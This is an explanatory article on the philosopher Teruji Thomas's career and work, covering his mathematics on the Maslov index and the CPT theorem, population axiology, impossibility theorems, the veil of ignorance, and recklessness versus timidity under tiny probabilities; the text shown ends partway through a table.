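# Teruji Thomas: career and work in population ethics, decision theory and epistemology

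## Education, posts and collaborators

Teruji Thomas is a philosopher at the University of Oxford who works mainly on ethics, decision theory and epistemology. Thomas came to philosophy from mathematics, holds a doctorate in each subject, and was a researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute until it closed in July 2025. Most of Thomas's philosophical publications are about how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people, or how to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. A smaller group is about what people can infer from the fact that they exist, or from when they exist.

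A population axiology ranks possible populations, which may differ in size and membership, from better to worse. The simplest is total utilitarianism, on which one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater. Suppose one possible world contains ten people with a welfare of 8 each, and another contains a hundred people with a welfare of 1 each. Total utilitarianism ranks the second world higher, because its total is 100 rather than 80, even though its people are much worse off. A view that goes by average welfare ranks the first higher. Many philosophers are unhappy with both views, and the search for a better one has run into impossibility theorems, which prove that no population axiology can satisfy every condition on a list of plausible ones.

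A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Its expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under total utilitarianism, a prospect with a one-in-ten chance of the hundred-person world and a nine-in-ten chance of an outcome worth nothing has an expected value of 10. Philosophers disagree about whether one should always prefer the prospect with the higher expected value, especially when the probabilities are tiny and the values enormous.

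### From mathematics to philosophy

Thomas's University of Oxford profile lists a PhD in mathematics from the University of Chicago in 2006, followed by a Junior Research Fellowship at Merton College, Oxford (2006–2009), and the Seggie Brown Research Fellowship at the University of Edinburgh (2009–2012). Thomas completed a DPhil (doctorate) in philosophy at Oxford in 2016, was a Research Fellow there from 2016 to 2018, and has been a Senior Research Fellow since 2018.

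On a personal page, Thomas describes the mathematical research as work in representation theory and algebraic geometry. Representation theory studies symmetries by turning them into matrices, so that linear algebra applies to them. For instance, each of a square's eight symmetries can be represented by a two-by-two matrix. Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that polynomial equations define, such as the circle x² + y² = 1.

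Vladimir Drinfeld advised Thomas's Chicago dissertation, *The Maslov Index as a Quadratic Space*, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Joaquin Teruji Thomas*. Drinfeld won the Fields Medal in 1990, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Vladimir Drinfeld* lists his research areas as algebraic geometry, group representations and automorphic forms. Thomas (2006) acknowledges in *The Maslov index as a quadratic space* that Drinfeld suggested the subject.

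The setting is a vector space with a symplectic form, a rule B that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and changes sign when the two vectors are swapped. In the plane, B(v, w) can be the signed area of the parallelogram that v and w span. A Lagrangian subspace has half the dimension of the whole space, and B gives zero for every pair of vectors in it. In the plane, the Lagrangian subspaces are the lines through the origin. Masaki Kashiwara had attached an invariant, the Maslov index, to any cyclic list of Lagrangian subspaces. But Kashiwara's index is a whole class of quadratic forms (expressions such as ax² + bxy + cy²), and Thomas wanted a single form, built from the subspaces alone.

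The quadratic space consists of polygons, each formed by laying end to end one vector from each subspace, where the vectors add up to zero. The form pairs two polygons v and w by summing B(vᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs in which i is greater than j, and any polygon that gives zero with every other counts as zero. For three different lines in the plane, the polygons are triangles with sides parallel to the lines, all scaled copies of one another, and the form gives plus or minus twice the triangle's area. Over the real numbers only the sign matters. Reversing the order of the three lines flips it, which is one of the basic properties of the Maslov index. The index is also additive, so when a polygon is cut along a diagonal, the index of the whole is the sum of the indices of the two pieces. Thomas derived such equalities from natural maps between the quadratic spaces themselves, whereas Kashiwara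 had equalities only between classes.

The original motive for this work was the Weil representation, which the French mathematician André Weil made famous. It assigns to each symmetry g of a symplectic space an operator on a space of functions. The representation's character maps g to the trace of this operator, which is the sum of the diagonal entries when the operator is a matrix. Standard constructions begin with an arbitrary choice, typically of one Lagrangian subspace, although the trace does not depend on it. In *The Character of the Weil Representation*, Thomas found formulas that do not require this choice. Over a finite field of odd size, the absolute value of the trace is the square root of the number of vectors that g fixes, and Thomas computes the remaining factor from g − 1. For a two-by-two matrix with determinant 1 and diagonal entries a and d, if a + d is not 2, the operator's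 trace is 1 when a + d − 2 is a square in the field and −1 when it is not.

Other mathematicians had already found parts of this, and some independently reached equivalent formulas for special cases. According to *The character of the Weil representation of a finite abelian group* (2023), Thomas's approach has the advantage of working uniformly for finite and local fields but requires a good deal of machinery; a more elementary but rather long proof came later.

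Thomas attributes the change of subject to collaboration on "some interdisciplinary projects", without saying there which ones. On the dates alone, one plausible candidate is a paper on physics written with Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who had published several papers on the philosophy of physics. It dates from April 2012, the last year of the Edinburgh fellowship, and Greaves's home page lists its journal publication under February 2014.

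The CPT theorem holds, roughly, that every relativistic quantum field theory has a symmetry that simultaneously exchanges particles with antiparticles (C, for charge), mirrors space (P, for parity) and reverses time (T). Greaves and Thomas (2012) point out in *The CPT Theorem* that nobody had given a rigorous and general proof for the theories in physics textbooks, which start from a Lagrangian, a formula in the fields and their rates of change from which the equations of motion follow. Particle physics textbooks verify the symmetry by calculation, case by case, for the fields of most interest. Mathematical physicists have a fully rigorous theorem, but it concerns axiomatic theories only loosely related to the ones used to predict experimental results.

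Their proof uses the Lorentz group, the symmetries of spacetime in special relativity. The group has four disconnected pieces, whose transformations mirror space, reverse time, do both or do neither. A continuous path connects an ordinary rotation to a transformation that reverses both space and time only if the transformations may have complex entries. The theories consist of polynomials in the fields and their derivatives, so any theory that is invariant under the transformations that neither mirror space nor reverse time is also invariant under their complex extension, which includes the combined reversal. This gives classical theories a symmetry that does not involve C, the exchange of particles and antiparticles. In quantum theory, time reversal also involves complex conjugation, which introduces C. Fields that change sign under a full rotation, such as the electron's, need a further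 argument with a larger group.

The theorem requires a theory to be polynomial, to respect the ordinary Lorentz symmetries, and to be invariant under Hermitian conjugation. The theory must also obey the spin-statistics connection, which governs how fields behave when they change places in a product. Greaves and Thomas know of no way to weaken these conditions substantially, and they give examples where the theorem fails because the spacetime is not of the right kind. In one example, a field in Galilean (pre-relativistic) spacetime is uniform across space and grows at a rate equal to its own value. The field's equation respects every ordinary symmetry of that spacetime, but no transformation that reverses time preserves the equation. Strictly, their result is about the formulas that specify a theory, and they say that extending it to the quantum theory itself needs an additional assumption.

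### The population ethics project and the Global Priorities Institute

Thomas moved from physics to moral philosophy with a second doctorate, again alongside Greaves, and wrote the thesis *Topics in population ethics* (2016). The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, sponsored a project on population ethics that Greaves directed, according to a University of Oxford page. The project was based at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*.

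The project's website, Population Ethics, starts from the common belief that the world has too many people. Whether it does depends partly on facts about resources and quality of life, but also on how much value, if any, there is in adding a person, and how to weigh that against effects on existing people. The same question arises in climate policy and in setting health care priorities, but usually goes unexamined. Thomas was a research fellow on the project and worked on problems that the impossibility theorems raise, including vagueness in moral concepts and how to act when it is indeterminate which option is better. Toby Ord, Theron Pummer and John Cusbert were among the project's earlier members.

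The Global Priorities Institute dates its founding to 2018, although Greaves, the founding director, dates the directorship from 2017 to 2022. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood, and tried to interest other academics in them. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for its operating costs, following earlier support in February 2023. The institute ran workshops and published a series of working papers, several of them by Thomas, before it closed at the end of July 2025.

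Thomas wrote many joint papers with members of this circle. *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024) was written with Greaves, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Mogensen, a moral philosopher at the institute, has also taught two graduate classes with Thomas. Thomas and Nick Beckstead wrote a paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values. Thomas and Christian Tarsney wrote about what happens to population axiologies other than the total view when the world is very large, and they wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on moral decision-making under uncertainty with MacAskill. Thomas has also written technical work on the foundations of utilitarianism under risk with David McCarthy and Kalle Mikkola.

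MacAskill is the author of *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book on the moral importance of future generations, and Thomas helped to make one of its tools precise. The tool is a way of judging how much an event matters through its effect on some feature of the world, which could be anything from a headache to the survival of civilisation. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, break the answer into three factors. Significance is the average value that the feature contributes per unit of time, persistence is how long the feature lasts, and contingency is how far the feature depends on the event. Let V be the total value that the feature contributes and T its duration, given that the event happens, and let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that the event makes to them. Then

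significance = ΔV/ΔT, persistence = T, contingency = ΔT/T,

and the product of all three is ΔV, the value that the event adds.

Their example has four periods, in which a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 respectively if present. The feature is present in all four periods if the event happens, but only in periods 2 and 3 if it doesn't. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 9/2, the average contribution over the two extra periods. The product is 9, the same as the sum of the contributions from periods 1 and 4. Using the factors saves no work in a case this simple. They are meant for cases where nobody can do the sum but somebody can estimate the factors. Even rough estimates can be useful, because historical events may differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

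When the outcome is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues assume that the aim is to maximise expected value, and they replace V and T with their expected values before calculating significance, persistence and contingency. They do not multiply separate estimates of the three factors' expected values, because the expectation of a product is not in general the product of the expectations.

The definitions fit best when an event makes a feature last longer and does little else. If the event makes the feature better without prolonging it, ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues also sketch an alternative in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. In the example, these are 15/4 and 3/5, and multiplying them by a persistence of 4 again gives 9. Significance then no longer depends on what would have happened otherwise, but contingency is harder to estimate. MacAskill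 and colleagues leave open which version will be more useful to decision-makers.

### Teaching and current post

Thomas supervises graduate students, some of whom have completed doctorates, and teaches classes for the BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy. Mogensen co-taught the classes on the fundamentals of decision theory (2019) and on moral philosophy (2020), and Greaves co-taught those on ethics (2017) and political philosophy (spring 2025). Thomas also gave a short lecture course on degrees of belief in 2017, and had earlier taught mathematics as a tutor and lecturer.

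In June 2026, almost a year after the Global Priorities Institute closed, the University of Oxford's philosophy faculty still listed Thomas as a Senior Research Fellow, along with Mogensen.

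## The thesis and later work in population ethics

Thomas wrote *Topics in population ethics* as four separate papers, under the supervision of Greaves and Ralf Bader. Two are about the impossibility theorems, another gives arguments for particular population axiologies, and the last is about personal identity and the badness of death.

### Gaps in the impossibility theorems

The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of wonderful lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies it, since enough people with a welfare of 1 have more total welfare than any given number of people with a welfare of 100. Many philosophers find the conclusion unacceptable, but theories that avoid it tend to conflict with other strong intuitions.

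Gustaf Arrhenius, whose six impossibility theorems are the best known, tried to prove that such conflicts are inevitable. In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) draws the usual lesson that choosing an axiology seems to amount to choosing which intuition to give up.

Thomas's simplified version of the first theorem uses the Quantity Condition. Under this condition, if everyone in a population has an equally good life and their welfare falls slightly but stays positive, adding enough people at the new level more than makes up for the loss. So some larger population at level 99 is better than ten people at level 100, a still larger one at level 98 is better again, and so on down to level 1. If "better than" is transitive, the last population is better than the first. The same reasoning applies to any number of people at level 100, which gives the Repugnant Conclusion.

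The argument also assumes that a finite number of small steps can lead from a wonderful life to one barely worth living. Thomas calls this assumption Small Steps in *Some possibilities in population axiology* (2018), the published version of the thesis's opening chapter, and describes an axiology on which it is false. Suppose that love and money are the only things that make a life good, and that any amount of love outweighs any amount of money. A welfare level is then a pair of whole numbers, such as (1, 0) for one unit of love and no money. This level is higher than (0, 1,000,000), and no amount of added money makes a loveless life as good. The population with more total love is better, and total money matters only if the totals for love are equal.

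Thomas calls this view total lexic utilitarianism. If lives barely worth living contain no love, then no number of them is better than a single life at (1, 0), and the Repugnant Conclusion is false. The Quantity Condition is still true if a "small" difference means a difference in money alone. Eleven people at (1, 0) are better than ten at (1, 5) because they have more love in total. Among loveless lives, enough extra people will make up for any loss of money that leaves each life worth living.

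The level (1, 0) can represent a wonderful life, even though a life with a single unit of love may sound barely worth living. Love and money only illustrate the ordering, in which infinitely many levels lie between (0, 0) and (1, 0). Arrhenius prefers to think that only finitely many levels lie between any two, and considers only one alternative, that there is always a further level between any two. The ordering by love and money fits neither description, because it has infinitely many levels between (0, 0) and (1, 0), but each level has another immediately above it, with one more unit of money.

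Thomas claims only that Small Steps lacks the intuitive force of the other conditions, not that it is false, and he gives an argument for it. The argument compares a life of a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one neutral minute with a life of one minute of that pleasure followed by a hundred neutral years. Shortening the pleasure by a millisecond at a time leads from the first life to the second in about three trillion steps, each of which is surely small.

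The Quantity Condition may also be stronger than the intuition behind it. The condition requires one standard of smallness for populations of every size, whereas the intuition may only be that, for each population, some drop in welfare is small enough. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed an axiology that fits the weaker idea. It gives n people with an average welfare of a the score (1 − 0.99ⁿ)a. Three people at level 100 score 2.97, and a large enough population at level 3 scores higher. But a thousand people at level 100 score about 99.996, and a population can beat that only if its average welfare is above 99.996. Ng's theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and its violation of the Quantity Condition does not seem a serious fault.

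All of Arrhenius's theorems except the first use another argument, either directly or as a step in the proof. For example, a thousand people at level 1 might be added to a population of ten people at level 100. This seems to make things no worse, since the added lives are good and no one else is affected. According to the Inequality Aversion Condition, a population of 1,010 people at level 2 is better than this unequal one if the badly off group is large enough. Total utilitarianism also ranks the equal population higher in this case, since the total rises from 2,000 to 2,020, but every life in it is barely worth living.

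Thomas argues that this condition has little to do with inequality. Total and total lexic utilitarianism both count a unit of welfare the same whoever receives it, so they seem to treat inequality the same way. But only total utilitarianism satisfies the condition. On the lexic version, no amount of extra money for the badly off makes up for the love that the well off would lose. The condition is also not obvious, since it is far from clear that tiny benefits to enough people could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world. Arrhenius derives it from the more appealing idea that gains to enough worse-off people can outweigh a small loss to one better-off person, but getting from small losses to large ones requires Small Steps again.

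In *Papers in Population Ethics* (Thornley 2023), Elliott Thornley, whose doctorate Greaves and Thomas supervised, accepts both criticisms but proves new impossibility theorems that do not depend on Small Steps. He had published this reply in 2021. The theorems are about prospects rather than populations. Arrhenius assumed, roughly, that a large enough gain elsewhere can compensate for a drop in one person's welfare. Thornley assumes instead that it can compensate for a slightly higher risk of such a drop.

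Suppose that total lexic utilitarianism ranks prospects by expected love, with expected money as the tie-breaker. An action gives money to a billion people but adds one in a million to somebody's risk of falling from (1, 0) to (0, 0). Expected love goes down by a millionth of a unit, so on this view the action makes things worse, however many people get the money. This is hard to believe, since people constantly take risks of that size for small conveniences. A million such increases would also take the risk from 0 to 1, so changes in probability provide the small steps that the welfare scale lacks.

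Thomas had already used an argument about risk against a similar view. Parfit proposed that each extra life worth living adds undiminished value, but that many wonderful lives are still better than any number of much poorer ones. In *Topics in population ethics*, Thomas lets A be a world of wonderful lives, Z a larger world of lives barely worth living, and Z+ a world like Z with ten times as many people. Thomas then compares the certainty of Z+ with a gamble that gives a tiny chance of A and otherwise Z. If Z+ is better than the gamble when the chance of A is one in a hundred, then the difference in value between A and Z can't be more than a million times the difference between Z+ and Z. But if extra lives add undiminished value, a world like Z+ with a trillion times as many lives is better than Z by more than that, and so better than A.

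Thomas's criticism of the original theorems still holds, since Thornley's results need extra premises about risk. But total lexic utilitarianism now looks like a much less promising way to avoid such results. Its defenders could ignore sufficiently small probabilities, though this creates problems of its own. Still, Thornley does not think the alternatives are clearly better. If enough good lives can always outweigh any population, then either the ranking of populations is radically incomplete, or the extra pain of two hangnails can turn a long life from good to bad.

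### Vagueness

In the thesis, Thomas also offers a response for people who accept Small Steps. Consider a thousand people in a row, each a millimetre shorter than the last. The first is two metres tall, and a millimetre never seems to make the difference between tall and not tall, so the last person, at about one metre, must be tall too. This is a sorites argument, and nobody accepts its conclusion. The usual explanation is that "tall" is vague. Thomas suggests that "better than" is vague too, and that the chain of populations leading to the Repugnant Conclusion fails for the same reason.

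In Thomas's simple model, a life is satisfactory if its welfare reaches a threshold at some indeterminate point between 10 and 100. The population with more satisfactory lives is better, and total welfare breaks ties. Lives at 101 are definitely satisfactory and lives at 1 definitely are not, so the Repugnant Conclusion is definitely false. When welfare drops from 57 to 56, the Quantity Condition fails only if the threshold lies between those levels. It does for one in ninety of the possible thresholds, so the condition is true to degree 89/90. Each step therefore seems right, although a long series of them leads to a false conclusion.

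Parfit had objected that in a sorites argument each step seems to make no difference, whereas here each population seems better than the one before. Larry Temkin, who concludes from such cases that "better than" may not be transitive, similarly objected that a series of taller and taller people could not end with somebody who isn't tall. Thomas answers by looking at welfare levels instead of populations. He asks, for each level, whether enough lives at that level would be better than the original wonderful population. The answer is yes for levels near the top, and if it is yes for one level, it seems to be yes for the next one down. This argument has the same form as the one about height. If the argument about levels fails because of vagueness, so does the argument about populations.

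Even on this response, if classical logic applies to vague terms, one of the steps must be false. There is then a point at which losing as little welfare as a grain of chocolate provides outweighs any number of additional good lives. Vagueness helps to explain why nobody can identify that point, but not why it exists. The view may also seem elitist, since a tiny loss to a well-off person can outweigh gains to many others. Thomas replies that the loss matters because it crosses the threshold, not because the person is well off, but concedes that models of this kind do not seem very promising in themselves.

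### The veil of ignorance

Thomas's positive arguments begin with an idea that the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi proposed independently, and that the philosopher John Rawls later named the veil of ignorance. The idea is to compare two societies impartially by asking which one a self-interested person would choose without knowing which of its members they would be. It is unclear what tastes or attitude to risk this imaginary person should have, or why their choice should matter to anyone else. On Thomas's version, which has no chooser, one population is at least as good as another if and only if an equal chance of each life in the first would be at least as good for an individual as an equal chance of each life in the second.

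*Topics in population ethics* derives this from three simpler principles. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 10 and Bob has 2, and compare this with two lotteries that depend on a coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ann 10, Bob 2 | Ann 10, Bob 2 |
| Swapped | Ann 10, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 10 |
| Shared | Ann 10, Bob 10 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |

Fixed and Swapped are equally good, because in both, one person gets 10 and the other gets 2, and it doesn't matter who gets which. Swapped and Shared are equally good, because in both, each person has a half chance of 10 and a half chance of 2. In Shared, Ann and Bob are certain to fare equally well, so its value depends only on how good its prospect is for each of them. The original population is therefore as good as a half chance of 10 and a half chance of 2 is for an individual.

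People who care about fairness or equality can resist each step. Peter Diamond suggested that tossing a coin can be fairer than deciding in advance, which would make Swapped better than Fixed. Roger Myerson pointed out that only Shared guarantees equality. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, may prefer a certain welfare of 1 to a half chance of 2 and a half chance of 0, even if the two are equally good for the person concerned.

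Thomas answers all three in a similar way. If Swapped were better than Fixed, it would presumably still be no worse after a tiny reduction in everyone's welfare. But the reduced lottery would then be no worse than Fixed despite being certain to turn out worse. Similarly, if Shared were better than Swapped, a slightly reduced Shared would be no worse than Swapped despite giving each person a worse prospect. This will persuade people who already lean towards utilitarianism. Someone who thinks that fairness has value of its own can accept that fairness is sometimes worth a small loss of welfare. Thomas allows for this by suggesting that the principles may describe only one part of overall value.

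When different people exist in different populations, the veil has to cover everyone who might exist. Suppose that there are four possible people and that two of them exist, with a welfare of 10 and 2. Behind the veil, this is a quarter chance of 10, a quarter chance of 2 and a half chance of never existing. If non-existence has a value of 0, the expected value is

¼ × 10 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 3,

which is the total welfare of 12 divided by 4. Every other population drawn from the same four people also gets its total divided by 4. Ranking populations from behind the veil is then the same as ranking them by total welfare, which is total utilitarianism.

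The result depends on what Thomas calls the risky existential question, which is how good or bad a chance of non-existence is for an individual. In a second population, only one of the four people exists, with a welfare of 11. If non-existence is worth 0, the first population scores 12/4 and the second 11/4, so the first is better. If non-existence is worth c, the first scores (12 + 2c)/4 and the second (11 + 3c)/4, so the first is better only if c is less than 1. Views that give non-existence a fixed value in this way are versions of critical-level utilitarianism, on which adding a person improves a population only if that person's welfare is above a fixed level.

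Many philosophers deny that existing can be better or worse for somebody than never existing. They might say that a prospect's value for a person is its value given that the person exists. Thomas finds this the most intuitive answer, but it leads to versions of average utilitarianism, on which the second population is better here, by 11 to 6. Or they might say that a prospect with a chance of non-existence is incomparable with any prospect that guarantees existence. But then populations are comparable only if they have the same expected size, so an axiology would provide almost no rankings in the cases for which people want one.

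The veil also counts against Ng's theory. Multiplying the number of people at every welfare level by a thousand leaves everyone's chances behind the veil unchanged, so it should not affect which of two populations is better. Yet Ng's formula ranks two people at level 9 above one person at level 10, and reverses that ranking when both populations are a thousand times larger.

### Utilitarianism without expected utility

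The argument for the veil came out of joint work with McCarthy and Mikkola. Their paper *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020) generalises a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that both individual and social value conform to expected utility theory, that whatever is better for some and worse for nobody is better overall, and that everyone counts equally. These assumptions imply that society should rank lotteries by expected total utility.

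The new theorem begins with any ranking of prospects by how good they are for an individual. The ranking must be transitive, but it may leave some prospects incomparable. The same n people exist in every outcome. For a lottery L, let Pᵢ(L) be the prospect that L gives to person i, and let

p(L) = (P₁(L) + … + Pₙ(L))/n

be the prospect of an equal chance of being in each person's position. Then there is exactly one social ranking that satisfies the following three axioms, and it ranks L at least as high as L′ if and only if p(L) is at least as good for an individual as p(L′).

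- *Anteriority*: two lotteries are equally good if each person faces the same prospect in both.
- *Reduction to Prospects*: if each of two lotteries gives everyone the same prospect and guarantees equal outcomes, the social ranking of the lotteries matches the individual ranking of those prospects.
- *Two-Stage Anonymity*: if a lottery has a certain chance of leading to one sub-lottery and otherwise leads to another, swapping people's positions within one of the sub-lotteries makes no difference.

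In the proof, McCarthy and colleagues replace L with an equal mixture of all the lotteries that result from rearranging people's positions in L. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that the mixture is as good as L. Everyone in the mixture faces the prospect p(L), so Anteriority implies that it is as good as a lottery in which everyone faces p(L) and is certain to fare as well as everyone else. Reduction to Prospects ranks lotteries of this kind by the prospect that everyone faces, so L is ranked by p(L).

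None of this requires the main axioms of expected utility theory. Some prospects can be incomparable, and some goods can be infinitely better than others, as love is in the earlier example. Even the central axiom, independence, can fail. Independence means that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If independence holds, the social ranking orders prospects by expected total utility, although utilities may have to be lists of numbers rather than single numbers.

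The theorem therefore covers some views that look very different from utilitarianism. Suppose we compare two prospects for an individual by finding the lowest welfare level at which their chances differ, and the prospect with the smaller chance of that level is better. Then two people at level 3 are better than one at level 2 and one at level 100, because social value depends first on the worst off. McCarthy and colleagues call all the rankings that the theorem covers "quasi utilitarian". A second theorem extends the result to populations of different sizes, with one mild constraint on how individuals' prospects of non-existence compare.

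### Neutrality and the badness of death

The last chapter of the thesis is about the principle of neutrality, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up as being "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Thomas uses the principle to interpret Jeff McMahan's account of time-relative interests. According to McMahan, someone's reasons to care about their own future depend on psychological connectedness, such as continuing memories and intentions, rather than on being the same person. Connectedness comes in degrees, so a future benefit matters less to someone with only weak links to the later self who would enjoy it. The death of a newborn may therefore be less bad for the newborn than the death of a young adult is for the young adult, even though the newborn loses more years.

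The implications of this for ethics are less clear. Population ethicists usually begin with the welfare of whole lives, which makes little sense if connectedness matters and identity does not. Thomas suggests that a later self with hardly any links to the present is rather like a new person, and that McMahan's account then has the same problems as the principle of neutrality. A crude version of neutrality, for example, makes us indifferent between creating good lives and creating bad ones. Thomas sketches two theories that capture the principle more plausibly, as a step towards a systematic version of McMahan's view.

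### Separability

Thomas wrote the chapter *Separability in Population Ethics* for *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022). An axiology is separable if people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. More exactly, for any populations A and B with some members in common, A is at least as good as B if and only if A without those members is at least as good as B without them.

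*Topics in population ethics* gives the main argument for this, which is that nobody should need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, or how distant aliens are faring, to decide whom to bring into existence now. Average utilitarianism fails this test. If a hundred people already exist at level 50, adding twenty people at level 10 would bring the average to about 43, while adding one person at level −50 would bring it to about 49. Average utilitarianism therefore favours creating the one terrible life, although it would favour the twenty good lives if the hundred people didn't exist.

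Some egalitarians reject separability because inequality depends on everyone in the population. A group of ten people all at level 6 is perfectly equal, as is a group of ten all at level 5. But if another ten people exist at level 5 in either case, only choosing the first group creates inequality. McCarthy has argued that some forms of egalitarianism are nevertheless separable.

Separability also narrows the range of possible axiologies when combined with four other assumptions: that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, that any two populations are comparable, that making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement, and that value has no sudden jumps. The only axiologies that remain add up a contribution from each person, as total utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism and prioritarianism do. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* cites Thomas's chapter, among other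 works, for this result.

Thomas notes in the thesis that this leaves a separable axiology only two ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It can make some goods infinitely better than others, which means giving up the assumption about jumps, or it can deny that a neutral life contributes nothing to the total. If neutral lives count negatively, adding people whose lives are just worth living makes the world worse.

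## Risk and tiny probabilities

The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion lowers welfare in small steps, and a large gain in numbers seems to make up for each loss. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) build a similar paradox from small drops in probability. Beckstead drafted the paper from a chapter of his 2013 doctoral thesis, and Thomas contributed most of the revisions and new ideas.

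In their example, somebody on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so each seems well worth making. But after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies that night. It seems absurd to give up a guaranteed year for such a small chance, however many years the last ticket would give.

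### Recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity

The general version applies to any good that comes in larger and larger amounts, such as years of life, lives saved or good lives created. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of prospects has at least one of three properties.

- *Recklessness*: for any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however tiny, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure.
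- *Timidity*: however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is a finite payoff x and a slight drop from p to q such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting any finite payoff, however large, with probability q.
- *Non-transitivity*: for some prospects A, B and C, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

Other philosophers use the name "fanaticism" for nearly the same thing as recklessness.

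To prove the result, suppose that a theory is not timid. Then, on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. If a drop of 0.1% counts as slight, then for any payoff x₀, some payoff x₁ with probability 0.999 is better than x₀ for sure. Similarly, some payoff x₂ with probability 0.999² is better than x₁ with probability 0.999. About 6,900 steps bring the probability down to one in a thousand, and more steps bring it as low as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than x₀ for sure. This works for any starting payoff and any final probability, so the theory is reckless.

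Beckstead and Thomas require that the probabilities close to any given one include a whole interval around it. Otherwise the permitted drops could get smaller and smaller, so that the probability approached a positive limit without ever passing it. With the requirement, once the probability is near such a limit, one slight drop reaches it and another goes below it. Total lexic utilitarians can block the argument about populations by denying that small steps lead from a wonderful life to one barely worth living, but no similar reply is available here because probabilities are just numbers between 0 and 1.

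### Ways to be timid

Under expected value theory, a chance p of getting y is worth p × v(y), where v(y) is the value of y. This is better than x for sure exactly when

v(y) > v(x)/p.

If value has no upper bound, some payoff y always satisfies this, so the theory is reckless. If value can't exceed 100 and x is worth 50, a 0.4 chance of anything is worth at most 40, so the theory is not reckless. Total utilitarianism puts no limit on the value of adding good lives, so it is reckless when combined with expected value theory. Giving priority to the badly off, or caring about equality, does not by itself impose a limit.

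Somebody who thinks value is unbounded might be timid because of risk aversion. Expected utility theory allows this, since the utility that guides risky choices can level off even if value doesn't. Lara Buchak's rival theory represents attitudes to risk by replacing the probability p with a weight r(p). This does not produce timidity in the same way, because r(p) × u(y) still grows without limit if the utility u(y) does.

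Another strategy is to ignore small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The simplest version ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But a half chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless specific ways those years could go, each so improbable that this version ignores it. Beckstead and Thomas instead formulate "tail discounting", which ignores the best and worst outcomes of a prospect, up to a threshold probability at each end, except to break ties. Tail discounting doesn't depend on how finely outcomes are described, but it gives strange results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Tail discounting also seems hardly less reckless, since with a threshold of 0.00001, any sure good is worse than a 0.000011 chance of something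 good enough.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a doctoral thesis that Mogensen and Thomas supervised, Kosonen (2022) argues that discounting small probabilities helps to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But discounting also violates the independence axiom. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below 1% and must choose between a 2% chance of saving a thousand people and saving one person for sure. The gamble is better, since it saves 20 people in expectation. Now suppose that either option will be available only if an event with a 10% probability occurs. The chance of saving a thousand falls to 0.2%, which they ignore, so saving one person now looks better. They might pay to switch to the safe option beforehand, and then pay to switch back if the event occurs. They lose money whether or not it occurs. Kosonen regards such money pumps as a difficult challenge for discounting. Bounded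 utility is also problematic because, combined with an axiology that adds up welfare, it can favour prospects that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

### The costs of timidity

On a timid theory, a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives might be no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas argue against this with an example about a raffle. There is a 0.1 probability that somebody draws the golden ticket, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer could redesign the machine to save 10,000 lives, but it would then have a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This seems much better. A second redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the machine fails. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a probability of 0.099, and nobody if it fails. If every change is an improvement, the last design is better than the first, contrary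 to the timid theory. A defender of timidity must say that, at some point, saving one more life if the machine fails matters more than saving ten times as many lives if it works, which is 99 times as likely.

Bounded theories also lead to extreme risk aversion at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the upper limit of value, and consider two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery can make the second gamble worse.

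The most discussed problem with timidity is that a timid person's choices depend on distant things that nobody can affect. Suppose we can create happy lives in one of two ways, where N is a trillion times n, and q is less than a trillionth of p.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier | n lives | n lives | 0 |
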